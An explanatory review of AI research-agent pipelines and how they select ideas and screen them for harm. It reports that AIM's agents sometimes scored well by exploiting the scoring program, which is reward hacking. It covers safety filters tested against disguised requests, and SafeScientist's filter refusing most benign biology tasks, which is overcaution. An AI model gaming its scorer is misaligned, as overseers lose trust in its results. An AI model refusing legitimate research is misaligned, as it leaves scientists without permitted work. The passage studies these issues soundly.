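Systems that revise ideas in response to a judge's criticism, as Co-Scientist does, may do worse than this, because the 0.38 comes from ideas that nobody had tailored to those judges. Jiang warns that optimising for a judge's score could produce impressive but empty proposals. In Jiang's example, a broad game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI agents scored 8.0 out of 10 but matched no later paper, while a specific plan to make image generators more efficient scored 7.33 and matched a paper with 53 citations.

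The risk is probably greater if the judge and the generator are similar models. They were trained on much of the same text, so a proposal that one rates as original is likely to be rated as original by the other, and both may miss the same flaws. The template-based AI Scientist is an extreme case, because the same model writes and scores each idea.

Using a judge from another company removes one obvious bias, but not all bias. In the research-question study, Gemini preferred GPT-5.5's questions to the authors' in 79% of cases and its own to the authors' in 70%, so it wasn't simply favouring its own work, but it still disagreed with the experts.

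In the 2024 Stanford study, the first author chose 49 ideas by hand from the agent's output, and only 17 of them were also among the LLM ranker's top 49. Reviewers gave the hand-picked set an average overall score of 5.34 and the ranker's set 4.85. The ranker had apparently left out some ideas that experts liked better, though the hand-picked set was one person's selection and these scores, too, were given before anyone had tried the ideas.

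## Who or what decides that an experiment is run

If the scores given to ideas before testing are poor predictors of which ones will work, it matters a lot who or what decides which ideas become experiments. An idea is only text until the experiment starts, which uses computing time or laboratory materials and can have effects outside the system.

### People and software as selectors

In the template-free AI Scientist that Sakana AI released, a person picks an idea from the list the software has generated, though a user could automate this step with a few lines of code that run the whole list. Once an idea is chosen, a single controlling program moves it through every stage without human intervention, according to Yamada and colleagues. The template-based version appears to try every idea that passes the literature search, so the main human decision there is to start the run.

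Scientists choose which experiments to run when the work needs a laboratory. *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* (Meares, 2026) describes a supervisor agent that allocates resources among Co-Scientist's other agents, but the system's final product is a synthesis for a human scientist. Scientists add different amounts of their own judgement to a system's ranking. Leukaemia specialists chose five drugs from Co-Scientist's list of thirty, whereas the researchers using Robin tested the top five entries in its ranking, so the ranking largely determined what they tested.

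In AI-Researcher, a pipeline from the University of Hong Kong, the model proposes five ideas and picks one to implement. Novelty checks also affect the choice in many systems because, as Liu and colleagues point out, they determine which ideas receive computing time and human attention.

### Scores that direct computing time

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScientist*, describe a system with an explicit formula for what to run. DeepScientist starts from an existing machine-learning method and looks for one that beats it. A language model reads the record of earlier ideas and results, then gives each new idea three scores from 0 to 100, for utility, quality and exploration value (how much the system might learn by trying something unfamiliar). The software combines them:

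priority = w₁ × utility + w₂ × quality + κ × exploration

It runs the idea with the highest priority and keeps the others in its memory, where they can inform later proposals. The weights w₁, w₂ and κ are settings of the system.

Suppose idea A scores 80, 75 and 20, and idea B scores 60, 60 and 70. If w₁ and w₂ are 1 and κ is 0.5, A wins by 165 to 155. If κ is 1, B wins by 190 to 175. Changing κ alone can therefore change which experiment runs, even if the model's scores for each idea stay the same.

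DeepScientist's formula is modelled on the upper confidence bound, a standard rule for choosing between options of uncertain value. The rule's exploration term normally comes from data and shrinks as an option is tried more often. In DeepScientist, a language model estimates this term, so the original rule's mathematical guarantees don't apply.

DeepScientist generated about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100 of them. Of those tested, 21 led to what Weng and colleagues count as scientific innovations, or about one in 52. The system used more than 20,000 GPU hours in total, or roughly 950 per innovation. It beat the best human-designed method on all three of its tasks, but the margins varied widely. In one setting of a task that involved identifying which agent caused a group of agents to fail, accuracy rose from 16.67% to 47.46%. On a task about generating text faster, the gain was 1.9%.

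We can't tell from the success rate alone whether the scores helped, because we would also need to know how often the low-priority ideas would have succeeded. The rate does suggest that choosing well is hard, and Weng and colleagues conclude that validation and filtering are the new bottleneck.

People chose the three tasks, reproduced the starting methods by hand, and had three experts verify outputs and filter out hallucinations, but they left the choice among ideas to the formula.

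### Selection while experiments run

In the template-free AI Scientist, selection continues after a person has picked an idea. The system organises its attempts at an experiment as a tree. Each attempt, or node, holds a plan, the code for it, the results and any error messages. The search repeats these steps:

1. A model writes a plan and code, and the program runs the code immediately.
2. If the code crashes, the program marks the node as buggy. If it runs, a model that can read images inspects the charts. A missing legend or a misleading chart also makes the node buggy.
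3. The program picks several nodes to develop in parallel. With a preset probability it takes a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise it takes a working node and tries to improve it.
4. To choose among the working nodes, GPT-4o considers their performance figures, how training progressed and the quality of the charts.

This is a best-first search, meaning that the system keeps building on whichever attempt currently looks best. It spends little time on obviously poor attempts, but it may put all its effort into an early attempt with good scores and neglect a slower but better approach. Developing several nodes at once reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

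Each of the four stages has its own tree search and its own rule for when to stop. The first stage ends when a prototype runs. The main experiments end when their computing budget runs out, as do the closing tests, which remove one component at a time. Yamada and colleagues give two different rules for tuning. In one passage, it ends when training has settled down and the code works on at least two datasets. In another, it ends when the code outperforms a baseline on measures that a language model defined right after the idea was generated. Under the second rule, a model would set the criteria for its own experiment.

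An LLM judge carries only one node from each stage into the next, so a poor first choice affects all the later code. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, the first preprint on the template-free version, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report that the system reruns the selected experiment several times with different random starting points to guard against lucky results. They also report that, in the main stage, the system suggests making experiments more complex if they finish much faster than the time allowed.

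A larger search seems to produce better manuscripts. In the later paper, Yamada and colleagues report that quality rose with the number of nodes, but they measured it with the Automated Reviewer rather than human readers.

### Dividing a budget among ideas

*AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents the Agentic Idea Manager, a more recent method that treats the division of resources as a separate problem. It sorts ideas into clusters, then ranks the clusters and the untested ideas within them by the results so far, how little is known about them and how new they are. A model then assigns each parallel branch either to exploit a promising direction or to explore an uncertain one, choosing first for the cluster and then for the idea. Another component sets how many branches run at once. Running more branches covers more ideas but gives the system less chance to learn from each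 result before choosing again.

AIM also audits the results. If the code tested something other than the chosen idea, the system rewrites the idea to match the code. If the code got its score by exploiting the scoring program, the system discards the result, although the experiment has already used the computing time.

One of the team's examples shows how exploration can find a good idea that a system would miss if it always ran its top-ranked one. The task was to select training data for a language model, and AIM had 33 ideas in four clusters. From the top cluster, it ran the ideas it had ranked first and fifth out of six. The first-ranked idea scored 0.119 and the fifth-ranked idea scored 0.377, which equalled the best result up to that point.

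Choi and colleagues compared AIM with other systems on ten tasks, running each three times with the same underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These are the average scores:

| System | Speeding up standard programs (5 tasks) | Model development and GPU programming (5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | 67.0% | 55.8% |
| ScientistOne, the strongest rival | 65.4% | 50.9% |
| DeepScientist | 61.9% | 33.5% |
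| AI Scientist, template-free | 56.8% | not reported |

AIM also reached ScientistOne's best score up to 3.1 times faster. The lead of 1.6 points is small, and about two-thirds of the 4.9-point lead comes from the data-selection task. On that task, a system called AdaEvolve, which keeps modifying code instead of choosing among ideas, scored 82.7 to AIM's 61.8. When the team removed AIM's components one at a time on another task, removing clustering and ranking lowered the score most, from 90.5% to 85.9%. That is decent evidence that organising the ideas helps, but it comes from a single task with a clear numerical score, and most research questions have no such score.

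Choi and colleagues also work out when it pays to spread experiments widely. Suppose there are K possible directions, G of them are close to the best, and the system tries T different ones. The chance of trying at least one good direction is

P = 1 − (K − G choose T) / (K choose T)

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from n. With 100 directions, five of them good, trying ten gives a chance of about 42%. The formula assumes that the good directions are equally likely to be anywhere, so it gives the odds of picking blindly. A ranking is useful only if it beats those odds, and the weak link between scores and results in the Stanford study suggests that many rankings may not beat them by much.

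### How people filtered the workshop papers

People did much of the choosing for the 2025 workshop submission. Yamada and colleagues describe three rounds. In the first, people checked whether an idea fitted the workshop's call for papers and whether current language models could carry it out. In the second, they removed experiments whose code had errors, whose design didn't match the hypothesis, or which had no successful node in the first two stages. In the third, they checked the manuscripts for broken citations, missing or duplicated figures, unclear legends and the wrong length.

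| Final paper | Ideas generated | Experimental attempts | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation (accepted) | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | the same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 |

For each of the three papers, people chose one idea, one attempt and one write-up. The accepted paper was the best of 24 write-ups, far more than either of the other two had. With only three papers, the link between more write-ups and acceptance may be a coincidence.

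In the 2025 preprint, Yamada and colleagues instead report two batches of around twenty ideas each, from which they chose two ideas and one idea respectively. The gap between twenty and 136 applied ideas is too large to be rounding. The later figures are probably more reliable, since they are broken down by paper. The preprint also lists "potential interest" as a reason for choosing ideas, which the later criteria omit. If interest did play a part, people supplied some of the scientific taste that the team says the system lacks.

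The preprint compares the choice of ideas to "deciding which experiments to fund or prioritize". The comparison is a good one, because choosing only three ideas avoided a large number of experiments. Those three took ten attempts each on average, so running all 161 ideas at that rate would have taken about 1,610 attempts instead of 30. Such a run could have produced the same three papers, but someone would still have had to find them or submit everything. The team says it wanted to learn whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it does so.

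Human filtering didn't guarantee sound experiments either. In the accepted paper, about 57% of the test data also appeared in the training data, which made it a much weaker test of generalisation. The team found the overlap by examining the code. They either missed it when they selected the paper or noticed it and thought the paper was good enough anyway.

### What the ethics board reviewed

The University of British Columbia's Behavioural Research Ethics Board approved the submission. In their ethics statement, Yamada and colleagues identify the workshop's peer reviewers as the human participants. The approved protocol required the team to tell reviewers that a small number of submissions were AI-generated, without saying which. Reviewers could opt out of reading such papers, and the team had to withdraw all its submissions afterwards, whatever the outcome.

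These conditions all concern the reviewers and what happened to the papers after review. The statement doesn't mention any review of the 161 ideas or of the code the system wrote to test them. The published evidence therefore indicates that the board approved the reviewers' participation, but not that it approved the generated research.

This is expected of a behavioural ethics board, whose job is to protect people who take part in studies. The machine's experiments used arithmetic expressions, standard datasets and pictures of crops, so a separate review would probably have raised few objections. But readers could easily take "the study had ethics approval" to mean that someone had examined the AI's research plans for possible harm, and nothing in the statement supports that.

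### What a human choice adds

People don't reliably hold back from risky research. At a 1954 US government hearing about his security clearance, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, explained how scientists had come to support the hydrogen bomb. He said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success.

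A technically sweet idea is roughly one that would rate highly for both interestingness and feasibility. A human selector may therefore be drawn to the same ideas as the software, for the same reasons. Oppenheimer was describing a Cold War weapons programme, so we can't infer from his remark how often scientists in general refuse to do something. Still, it is a good reason not to treat human approval as a safeguard in itself.

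The same episode also shows that a human decision can give people a chance to object and make it clear who is responsible. In 1949 a committee chaired by Oppenheimer was asked for advice before the government went ahead, and it advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. It's hard to say how much of the objection was moral, because the design available at the time was poor, and Oppenheimer doubted that the report would have had the same tone if the committee had known about the better design of 1951. President Truman decided against the committee's advice in January 1950, and everyone knew that the decision was his.

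DeepScientist's formula doesn't include a point where a person can reject an idea. One idea always scores highest, and the software runs it unless the developers have added a rule against it. A person reading the list can reject an idea for a reason nobody thought of in advance, including that it seems dangerous, or reject them all. The workshop team had three chances to do this for each paper, though its published criteria covered only fit, feasibility and quality.

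A person who picks an idea can also be held accountable for it. If software picks one of 5,000 ideas and the experiment causes damage, the user can say that they only chose the topic, and the developers can say that they only set the weights. It's possible that none of them read the idea before the experiment ran. But when people are held accountable, they can be punished for caution as well as recklessness. The charges against Oppenheimer, for example, included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

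A person who approves an idea does not necessarily review the experiments that test it. After a person picks an idea for the template-free AI Scientist, the models write a new plan and new code for every node in the search tree without needing anyone's approval. DeepScientist's coding agent works inside a sandbox, but it has full permissions there and can access the internet. In a laboratory, people usually have to order materials and carry out the steps, which gives them more chances to notice that something is wrong.

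Human approval takes time, but not always a prohibitive amount. Spending ten minutes on each of the roughly 1,100 ideas that DeepScientist tested would have taken about 183 hours, or 61 hours for each of the three experts who supervised the project. That is a lot of work, but little compared with 20,000 hours of GPU time. Keeping reviewers attentive is harder, because a person who has already approved several hundred harmless proposals may not read the next one carefully.

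## Where pipelines screen ideas for harm, and where they do not

A person who approves ideas for quality may not consider whether they are dangerous, and some pipelines run ideas without human approval. Developers can add an automatic check for harm, but AI scientist systems differ widely in whether they have one and when it runs.

A pipeline can screen the research goal for harm before proposing any ideas, or it can screen each idea, the plan and code for an experiment, or the finished paper. The underlying language model may also refuse a request, regardless of the software around it.

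Checking the goal takes little work because each run has only one, but the goal may reveal very little about the risk. In Sakana AI's cloud-lab example, the user asks for new and interesting biological materials, an unobjectionable goal. The danger appears only when the system proposes a particular substance or, later, works out how to make it. A check on the finished paper can use the most information, but it comes too late to prevent the experiment.

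### Four systems compared

Two other systems are useful comparisons for the AI Scientist and Co-Scientist. *TINYSCIENTIST* (Yu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a small open-source framework that turns a user's request into a finished paper. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Australian company Explore Science that designed three psychology studies and collected data from people online.

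"None found" means the developers' published prompts and descriptions contain no such check, though the software may have one. "None exists" means the system has no such stage.

| Where the check sits | AI Scientist (both versions) | Co-Scientist | TinyScientist | Explore Science's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research goal | None found | Automatic safety review; classifiers announced in May 2026 | Safety checker rates the request | People restricted the studies to approved tasks |
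| Idea | None found | Safety review that can exclude a hypothesis | Safety filter; ethics-advisor prompt | None found |
| Experiment plan | None found | None found as a separate step | Safety filter at the coding stage | Ethics committee approval; a person checked the settings and launched the study |
| Finished paper | Ethical-concerns field in the review | None exists, because the system writes no paper | Safety filter; ethical-concerns field | None found |
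| Model's own refusals | Vary with the model | Gemini's built-in safeguards | Vary with the model | Vary with the model |

"None found" is stronger evidence that a system has no harm check when the paper describes the system in detail. Yamada and colleagues print the AI Scientist's prompts at length, so an instruction that doesn't appear there is probably not in the prompts. Explore Science treats its workflows as proprietary and describes them only in outline, so its system could easily contain a check that the paper doesn't mention.

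### The AI Scientist's prompts

The prompts for generating ideas contain no instruction to judge harm. In the template-based version, the only call for caution concerns the model's ratings.

A model that recognised a dangerous idea during the novelty check could stop it only by giving a false verdict about its novelty.

In the template-free version, the model has no action for withdrawing an idea as too dangerous, so it would have to change the proposal or keep searching until it ran out of rounds. The reflection prompt lists quality, novelty and feasibility as factors to consider, followed by "any other factors that you think are important". A capable model might well raise harm as one of these, but harm isn't listed, and the next instruction is to refine and improve the proposal.

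Users who thought of it could add their own rule, such as a ban on work on malware, to the topic description, which both versions send to the model with every new idea.

### "Risk Factors and Limitations"

The idea record in the template-free version ends with a field called "Risk Factors and Limitations". The name suggests a safety assessment, but the prompt doesn't define it. The published example is the training-penalty idea behind the accepted workshop paper. The model listed five risks:

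- The penalty may work on some datasets and tasks but not others.
- A badly balanced penalty could lower accuracy on the main task.
- Calculating the penalty takes extra time and computing resources.
- In complex subjects, it may be hard to define the structure that the network should learn.
- The method may not scale to very large models or datasets.

All five concern whether the method will work. That is a reasonable interpretation of the field, because the prompt calls for something like a grant proposal, where "risk" usually means the chance that the project fails.

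The answer also suits the idea, since a training penalty tested on arithmetic is very unlikely to hurt anyone and a list of far-fetched dangers would have been padding. This example can't show what the model would write about a hazardous idea, and the model might well use the field to warn of toxicity or misuse. But the workflow that Yamada and colleagues describe has no step in which an entry in this field stops an experiment, so a warning would help only if a person read it and acted on it.

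### Checks during and after the experiment

The AI Scientist checks its experiments many times, but not for harm. In the template-free version, OpenAI's o3 criticises the code after each run, and another model inspects the charts. A further prompt instructs a model to identify the biggest issue in an experiment and suggest a fix. This model receives the hypothesis, the code, the numerical results, and feedback on the figures and the running time. It could notice a harmful effect in the code, but the prompt does not direct it to look for one.

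The first explicit question about ethics is in the Automated Reviewer's form, which has a field for ethical concerns alongside the strengths, weaknesses and scores. TinyScientist has a very similar form, in which the ethics field is true or false. The accept or reject decision is a separate field, so a "true" doesn't automatically reject the paper.

The reviewer also sees only the manuscript's account of the experiments. Yamada and colleagues mention that a future version could read the experiment logs. The manuscript isn't a reliable substitute for them. In one paper, the system reported using V100 graphics cards, although the experiments had run on H100s and it had no way of knowing the hardware. That mistake was harmless, but a manuscript could also leave out something dangerous that an experiment had done, and the reviewer would have no reason for concern.

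The review's ethics field could still be useful when the information itself is dangerous, such as a working method for breaking into computers. The review may then be the last automatic check before the paper circulates. But the team validated the reviewer against conference decisions to accept or reject papers, which provides little evidence that it can spot ethical problems.

### What the AI Scientist's developers say about danger

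Yamada and colleagues list "unethical or dangerous experiments" among their concerns in the main paper, along with overwhelmed peer review and lost jobs. The supplement's section on limitations and broader impact repeats the cloud-lab scenario and adds a second one, in which someone asks the system for novel software and it produces malware.

The malware scenario is the more immediate of the two because it doesn't need a laboratory. The AI Scientist already writes and runs code, so a user would only have to change the topic.

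In response, the team calls for urgent research on making such systems explore safely and consistently with human values. That is a reasonable long-term aim, but it doesn't help someone running the software today decide which ideas to reject. The team also recommends strict sandboxing, which limits what the code can reach. Sandboxing can contain a badly behaved program, but it doesn't check whether the idea behind the program was a good one to pursue.

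### Co-Scientist's safety reviews

Gottweis and colleagues give Co-Scientist a safety criterion, but it is a weak safeguard on its own because a model comparing two hypotheses can favor the much more novel one despite a safety concern. In the team's ALS example, the attributes in the research plan didn't include safety.

Co-Scientist therefore also has reviews that can stop a goal or a hypothesis outright. The team's first preprint, from February 2025, describes how they work:

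1. An automatic review assesses the research goal when the scientist enters it. If the goal looks unsafe, the system rejects it.
2. Another review assesses the hypotheses, even if the goal has passed. The system keeps a potentially unsafe hypothesis out of the tournament, stops developing it and doesn't show it to the user.
3. The meta-review agent summarises the directions the research is taking. The system uses this overview to monitor the run and alerts the user if a direction looks unsafe.

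The hypothesis review is the check that could catch a case like the cloud-lab example, where a harmless goal leads to a harmful proposal. Monitoring helps with slower changes. The evolution agent keeps revising the leading hypotheses, so a run could drift from disease biology towards something hazardous in small steps that each look acceptable.

Hiding rejected hypotheses keeps dangerous information from malicious users, as intended, but a scientist with a legitimate project also doesn't learn that anything is missing and so can't object. This matters most in fields where the same knowledge can help or harm. For example, Co-Scientist's top-ranked explanation of how certain DNA elements spread between bacteria bears on antimicrobial resistance. Researchers need such knowledge to fight resistance, but an overcautious screen could reject it as a guide to spreading resistance, removing the correct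 answer without telling them.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind announced further safeguards for Co-Scientist. Because the system is proficient in the life and physical sciences, the company arranged independent evaluations of whether people could misuse it in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. It used the findings to develop classifiers that flag unethical research goals and limit the unsafe information the system gives to users.

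A separate classifier is safer than instructions in the main prompt alone, because a user who bypasses those instructions in the hypothesis-writing model still has to get past the classifier. Checking the output also helps when a harmless-looking goal leads to hazardous text.

Google DeepMind published no results with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell how many harmful goals the classifiers catch or how many legitimate ones they flag. It is also unclear whether the system refuses a flagged goal, sends it to a person for review or only attaches a warning. These responses would have very different effects on someone determined to misuse the system.

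Any later screening, including of the experiments, is up to the scientists and their institutions. Google DeepMind tells users that they are responsible for decisions based on the system's output.

### TinyScientist's checker

TinyScientist divides a project into thinking, coding, writing and reviewing. Its Checker component controls spending and safety, with safety filters for every stage except writing. In a published example, the user wants to study how to protect patient data in health systems. The Checker rates the request as safe and gives its reasons, including that the research has no obvious harmful application. It also records that the wording doesn't look like an attempt to trick the model.

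Another prompt asks a model to act as a research ethics advisor, identifying risks in an idea and suggesting changes that make it more responsible while keeping its scientific value. Revision suits a good project with a fixable problem. For example, a plan to analyse health records without permission could become a study of patients who have agreed to take part. Revision is less suitable when the purpose itself is harmful, because the new version may sound more responsible and still contain the dangerous part.

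TinyScientist's filters can stop a risky idea before any experiment runs. In a small test, its Checker blocked most risky biology requests at the thinking stage, before the system had written any code. TinyScientist also pauses for a person if an experiment fails or departs from its plan, which gives the user another chance to notice a problem.

Yu and colleagues also compare their framework with others, and some of their ratings are puzzling. They credit the 2024 AI Scientist, but not Co-Scientist, with "safety control", even though the Co-Scientist preprint they cite describes its safety reviews. They don't define the term, so they may have counted something other than screening ideas for harm. A single tick for safety isn't very informative anyway, since it could mean a check on the goal or a box on a review form.

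### Human participants and a pre-approved set of tasks

The Bellberry Human Research Ethics Committee in Australia reviewed and approved the Explore Science project before the system's study recruited anyone. Then 288 people took part online. The studies used three existing measures: a test of visual memory, a test of mentally rotating objects and a questionnaire about how vividly people picture things.

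The researchers told the system which tasks it could use, partly because of ethics requirements. Within those limits, it formed hypotheses, planned the studies and wrote the code to set up recruitment on Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies. It could have launched the study with one more command, but the team had a person check the settings and launch it. Two researchers monitored messages from participants while the study ran.

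In effect, people screened the set of possible experiments instead of each idea. If the tasks are harmless, testing almost any hypothesis about them is harmless to the participants. The second and third studies used new hypotheses to analyse data from the first, so they exposed nobody to anything new. This is a sensible way to give software some freedom, but it requires people to list the acceptable procedures in advance, which is much easier for three established psychology tasks than for an open-ended search for new chemicals.

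The safeguard also came from outside the system's method of choosing ideas. Wehr and colleagues describe agents that review ideas and check their novelty and feasibility, but none that checks for harm. The list of permitted tasks is optional, and without it the system chooses its own research fields.

### What ethics boards usually leave out

A research ethics board considers whether participants have given informed consent, what could happen to them and who will see their data. Separate committees review the treatment of laboratory animals. Neither normally judges whether someone could misuse the results.

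The main US federal regulation on human research directs ethics boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among the risks they weigh. There is a good reason for this rule, because a board that could block a study over its political consequences would have a lot of power over what researchers may find out. Boards in Australia and Canada follow their own guidelines but also concentrate on participants.

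Suppose an AI scientist system designed an online study of which messages are best at changing people's minds. A review board could easily approve it if the messages were mild and the participants had agreed to read them. The board would have done its job, but nobody would have assessed the main danger, which is that the results might help someone manipulate voters.

Research without people or animals usually doesn't go to an ethics board. Laboratories that handle pathogens often also answer to a biosafety committee, and some governments require reviews of possible misuse for certain work with dangerous pathogens and toxins. These arrangements cover some of the worst biological risks but offer little protection against a pipeline that writes malware on a rented computer.

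### What a model's own refusals add

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models to refuse some dangerous requests. A pipeline that uses these models has this protection even if its developers add no screening of their own, and if it uses several models, more than one may have a chance to refuse. In the template-free AI Scientist, OpenAI's o3 proposes the idea and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code. The first coding prompt contains the idea, so Claude could refuse to write code for a project that o3 had proposed.

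When the system later tunes an experiment, the coding model receives the existing code and a description of the setting to adjust, but not the original idea. The model may therefore carry out this small task even if it would have refused the whole project.

The protection also depends on which model the user chooses. Yamada and colleagues ran the template-based version with four models, two of which, DeepSeek Coder and Llama 3.1 405B, are open-weight. Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it to refuse less often.

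It's also unclear what a pipeline does when its language model refuses a request. The AI Scientist's software requires replies in an exact format, so it may treat a refusal as a malformed answer and send the request again. The published workflow includes further attempts after errors but no procedure for recognising a refusal and ending the project.

### Whether the AI Scientist needs a check now

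The system arguably doesn't need a harm check. Neither its published experiments nor its fifty ideas about grokking could plausibly injure anyone, so a check would probably have passed all fifty. It could also have raised false alarms, as novelty checks do, and discarding good ideas for no benefit is worse than having no check. If the research did involve people or pathogens, an ethics board or biosafety committee would probably have to approve it, and the model providers already try to block plainly malicious requests.

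The opposing argument is that the design is spreading. Yamada and colleagues suggest extending it to laboratory sciences, and others have already reused parts of it. Wehr and colleagues extended the AI Scientist's format for ideas and used it to plan research with human participants. TinyScientist's novelty prompt repeats much of the AI Scientist's almost word for word, including the instruction to be a "harsh critic". The TinyScientist team noticed what the prompts omitted, but developers who don't notice will copy the omissions too. Sakana AI has also released the code for both versions under a licence that permits reuse, so a person outside any institution can use the system on a new subject without asking a board.

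The case against a check is convincing for the team's published experiments, but much less so for the system's design. The experiments are low-risk because of their topic, data and equipment, and a user can change all three without changing the prompts. Institutional review doesn't fill the gap, since boards rarely consider misuse and many users won't have a board. A basic check would add roughly one model call per idea, which costs little compared with producing a whole paper. A more serious objection than cost is that the check might reject legitimate research and still miss dangerous ideas, so its value depends on its accuracy.

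## How well risk screening works in tests

A risk screen can wrongly pass a hazardous request or wrongly block a harmless one, so a fair test needs both kinds of request.

### What Google has reported

The public evidence on Co-Scientist's screening is thin. In their *Nature* paper, Gottweis and colleagues put the safety details in a supplementary note. The main text and methods don't report how many dangerous goals the team tried or what share the system rejected.

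They do give such figures for other tasks of the reflection agent, which reviews hypotheses. The team gave it already published ideas, which it should have rated as not novel. The agent gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. The paper's summary of these tests includes no similar comparison for safety. One would be useful because the agent's preliminary safety assessment also runs without web search, so it could plausibly miss a recently published hazard in the same way. However, judging danger usually depends less on the latest papers than judging novelty does.

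Google DeepMind also gave no results when it announced its independent misuse evaluations in May 2026. A list of the dangerous goals could help a malicious user, so there is good reason to withhold it. But the number of goals, who or what wrote them, and the rejection rates for dangerous and harmless goals would reveal much less.

### SafeScientist and its test set

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeScientist*, published many more details about their own system. They built it at the University of Illinois on top of the TinyScientist framework, with safeguards at four points:

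1. A prompt monitor screens the user's request. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, assesses what the request means, and a component called SafeChecker looks for signs of an attempt to trick the model. The system rejects the request if either one flags it. SafeChecker can also issue a warning for research that is risky but still worth pursuing.
2. A monitoring agent follows the discussion in which other agents develop the idea, and objects if it turns towards something harmful.
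3. A tool monitor checks how the system operates simulated laboratory equipment.
4. An ethical reviewer checks the draft paper against the ethics guidelines of major conferences, and the system revises the draft.

The team's benchmark, SciSafetyBench, has 240 risky research tasks in physics, chemistry, biology, materials science, information science and medicine. Each field has ten tasks for each of four sources of risk: an openly malicious user, a malicious user who hides the purpose, a well-meant project with harmful side effects, and legitimate work that is dangerous to carry out. Language models with web research tools proposed the tasks, and human experts checked and refined them. Another 120 tasks involve 30 laboratory tools.

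Refusal isn't always the right response to these tasks. One of the team's examples of dangerous but legitimate work is a protocol for handling toxic beryllium dust while testing alloys. A good research assistant would help make that protocol safe. Half of the 240 tasks involve no harmful intent, so a system that refused all 240 would block a lot of legitimate research.

### Where the safety gain comes from

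On 20 randomly selected biology tasks, Zhu and colleagues compared their system with the AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, another pipeline that writes research papers. They tested only the literature review and the writing, not the experiments, which the original pipeline couldn't run for these tasks. GPT-4o scored the results, with 5 as the best score.

| System | Requests rejected | Overall quality | Safety |
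|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 0% | 3.20 | 2.45 |
| Agent Laboratory | 15% | 3.18 | 2.45 |
| SafeScientist without the prompt monitor | 0% | 3.40 | 3.30 |
| SafeScientist with SafeChecker | 90% | 3.50 | 4.83 |

The team reports that safety improved by about 35% with no loss of quality. This matches the version without the prompt monitor, whose safety score of 3.30 is 34.7% higher than 2.45. That version completed all 20 tasks and scored slightly higher than the AI Scientist on quality, so the claim is fair for this small sample.

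The 4.83 safety score is much less impressive, because the team gave every rejected task a 5. With 18 of the 20 tasks rejected, the two remaining papers must have averaged about 3.25 for safety, which is no better than the papers from the version without the monitor. The quality scores in that row exclude rejected tasks, so they come from just those two papers. If the sample was evenly divided among the four sources of risk, the system rejected at least eight of the ten tasks in which the user meant no harm. That could be a serious problem for a biologist, and the quality scores don't measure it.

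GPT-4o is also SafeScientist's default model, so the same model ran the system and judged its safety. To check the judge, the team compared its scores with human ratings of 30 ideas and found a correlation of 0.80. This is a good result, but the team chose ideas from across the range of scores, which tends to give a higher correlation than a random sample would. Three annotators each rated ten different ideas, so the comparison doesn't show how much people would agree about the same idea.

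Changing the underlying model affected the safety score more than adding the safeguards did. The average safety score was 2.77 with Llama 3 70B and 3.89 with GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 also had the lowest quality score, 1.00, so there may be a trade-off between safety and quality that the main comparison doesn't show.

### How the individual layers did

The team tested the prompt monitor on all 240 tasks. The combined filter rejected 86.7% of the plain requests, compared with 65.0% for GPT-4o on its own. When the team disguised the requests in seven different ways, the combined filter rejected between 54% and 100% of them, while GPT-4o rejected none under two of the disguises. A filter's success with plain requests is therefore a poor guide to how well it would stop someone trying to get past it. The test also included no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how often the combined filter would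 wrongly reject them.

It is unclear whether the published results for the discussion monitor are real measurements. Zhu and colleagues report that a defensive agent raised the safety score of biology ideas from 2.31 to 2.54 when it joined the initial discussion, and to 3.91 when it worked with the agent that writes the final summary. They label each value a placeholder in the caption of their results table but discuss the same numbers as findings in the text. It is better not to rely on these numbers until the team clears this up.

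The tool monitor has the most convincing results, because a program determined whether each action was safe using fixed rules, such as the maximum pressure and temperature for a simulated high-pressure reactor. When a malicious instructor tried to make the system use the tools dangerously, the monitor raised the share of safe tool calls from 5.8% to 47.5%. With ordinary instructions, the share rose from 43.3% to 50.0%, so half of the calls still broke a safety rule. That increase amounts to eight of the 120 tasks and could be due to chance.

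### Why a better paper isn't a safer experiment

To test the ethical reviewer, the team compared the draft and revised papers for 20 tasks from each of the six fields. The revised papers' ethics scores were 44.4% higher on average.

Comparing a paper's scores before and after ethical review measures improvement in the text. Suppose a system has already tested a drug on animals without pain relief, and the ethical reviewer objects to the draft. The revised paper might discuss animal welfare at length, admit the problem and recommend better practice in future. It would deserve a higher score than the draft, but the animals would have suffered just as much. A check before the experiment could have required pain relief or stopped the study.

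This difference matters more because the team instructs the judge to pay close attention to how specific and robust the proposed safeguards are, and to reserve high scores for work with well-defined controls. A system can therefore raise its score by describing access controls and oversight committees that nobody has set up. In the worst case, the revised paper is more misleading than the draft, because readers assume the safeguards were in place.

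Revision can still remove dangerous information before a paper circulates, but an average ethics score doesn't show how often the reviewer removed such information and how often it only added reassuring paragraphs.

### Refusals by newer models

Several 2026 benchmarks test whether current models refuse hazardous scientific work, and some also measure how often they refuse legitimate work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as agents that could open files and use tools. Some models ran in two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), making 16 model-harness combinations. Each combination attempted each of 107 biology tasks three times.

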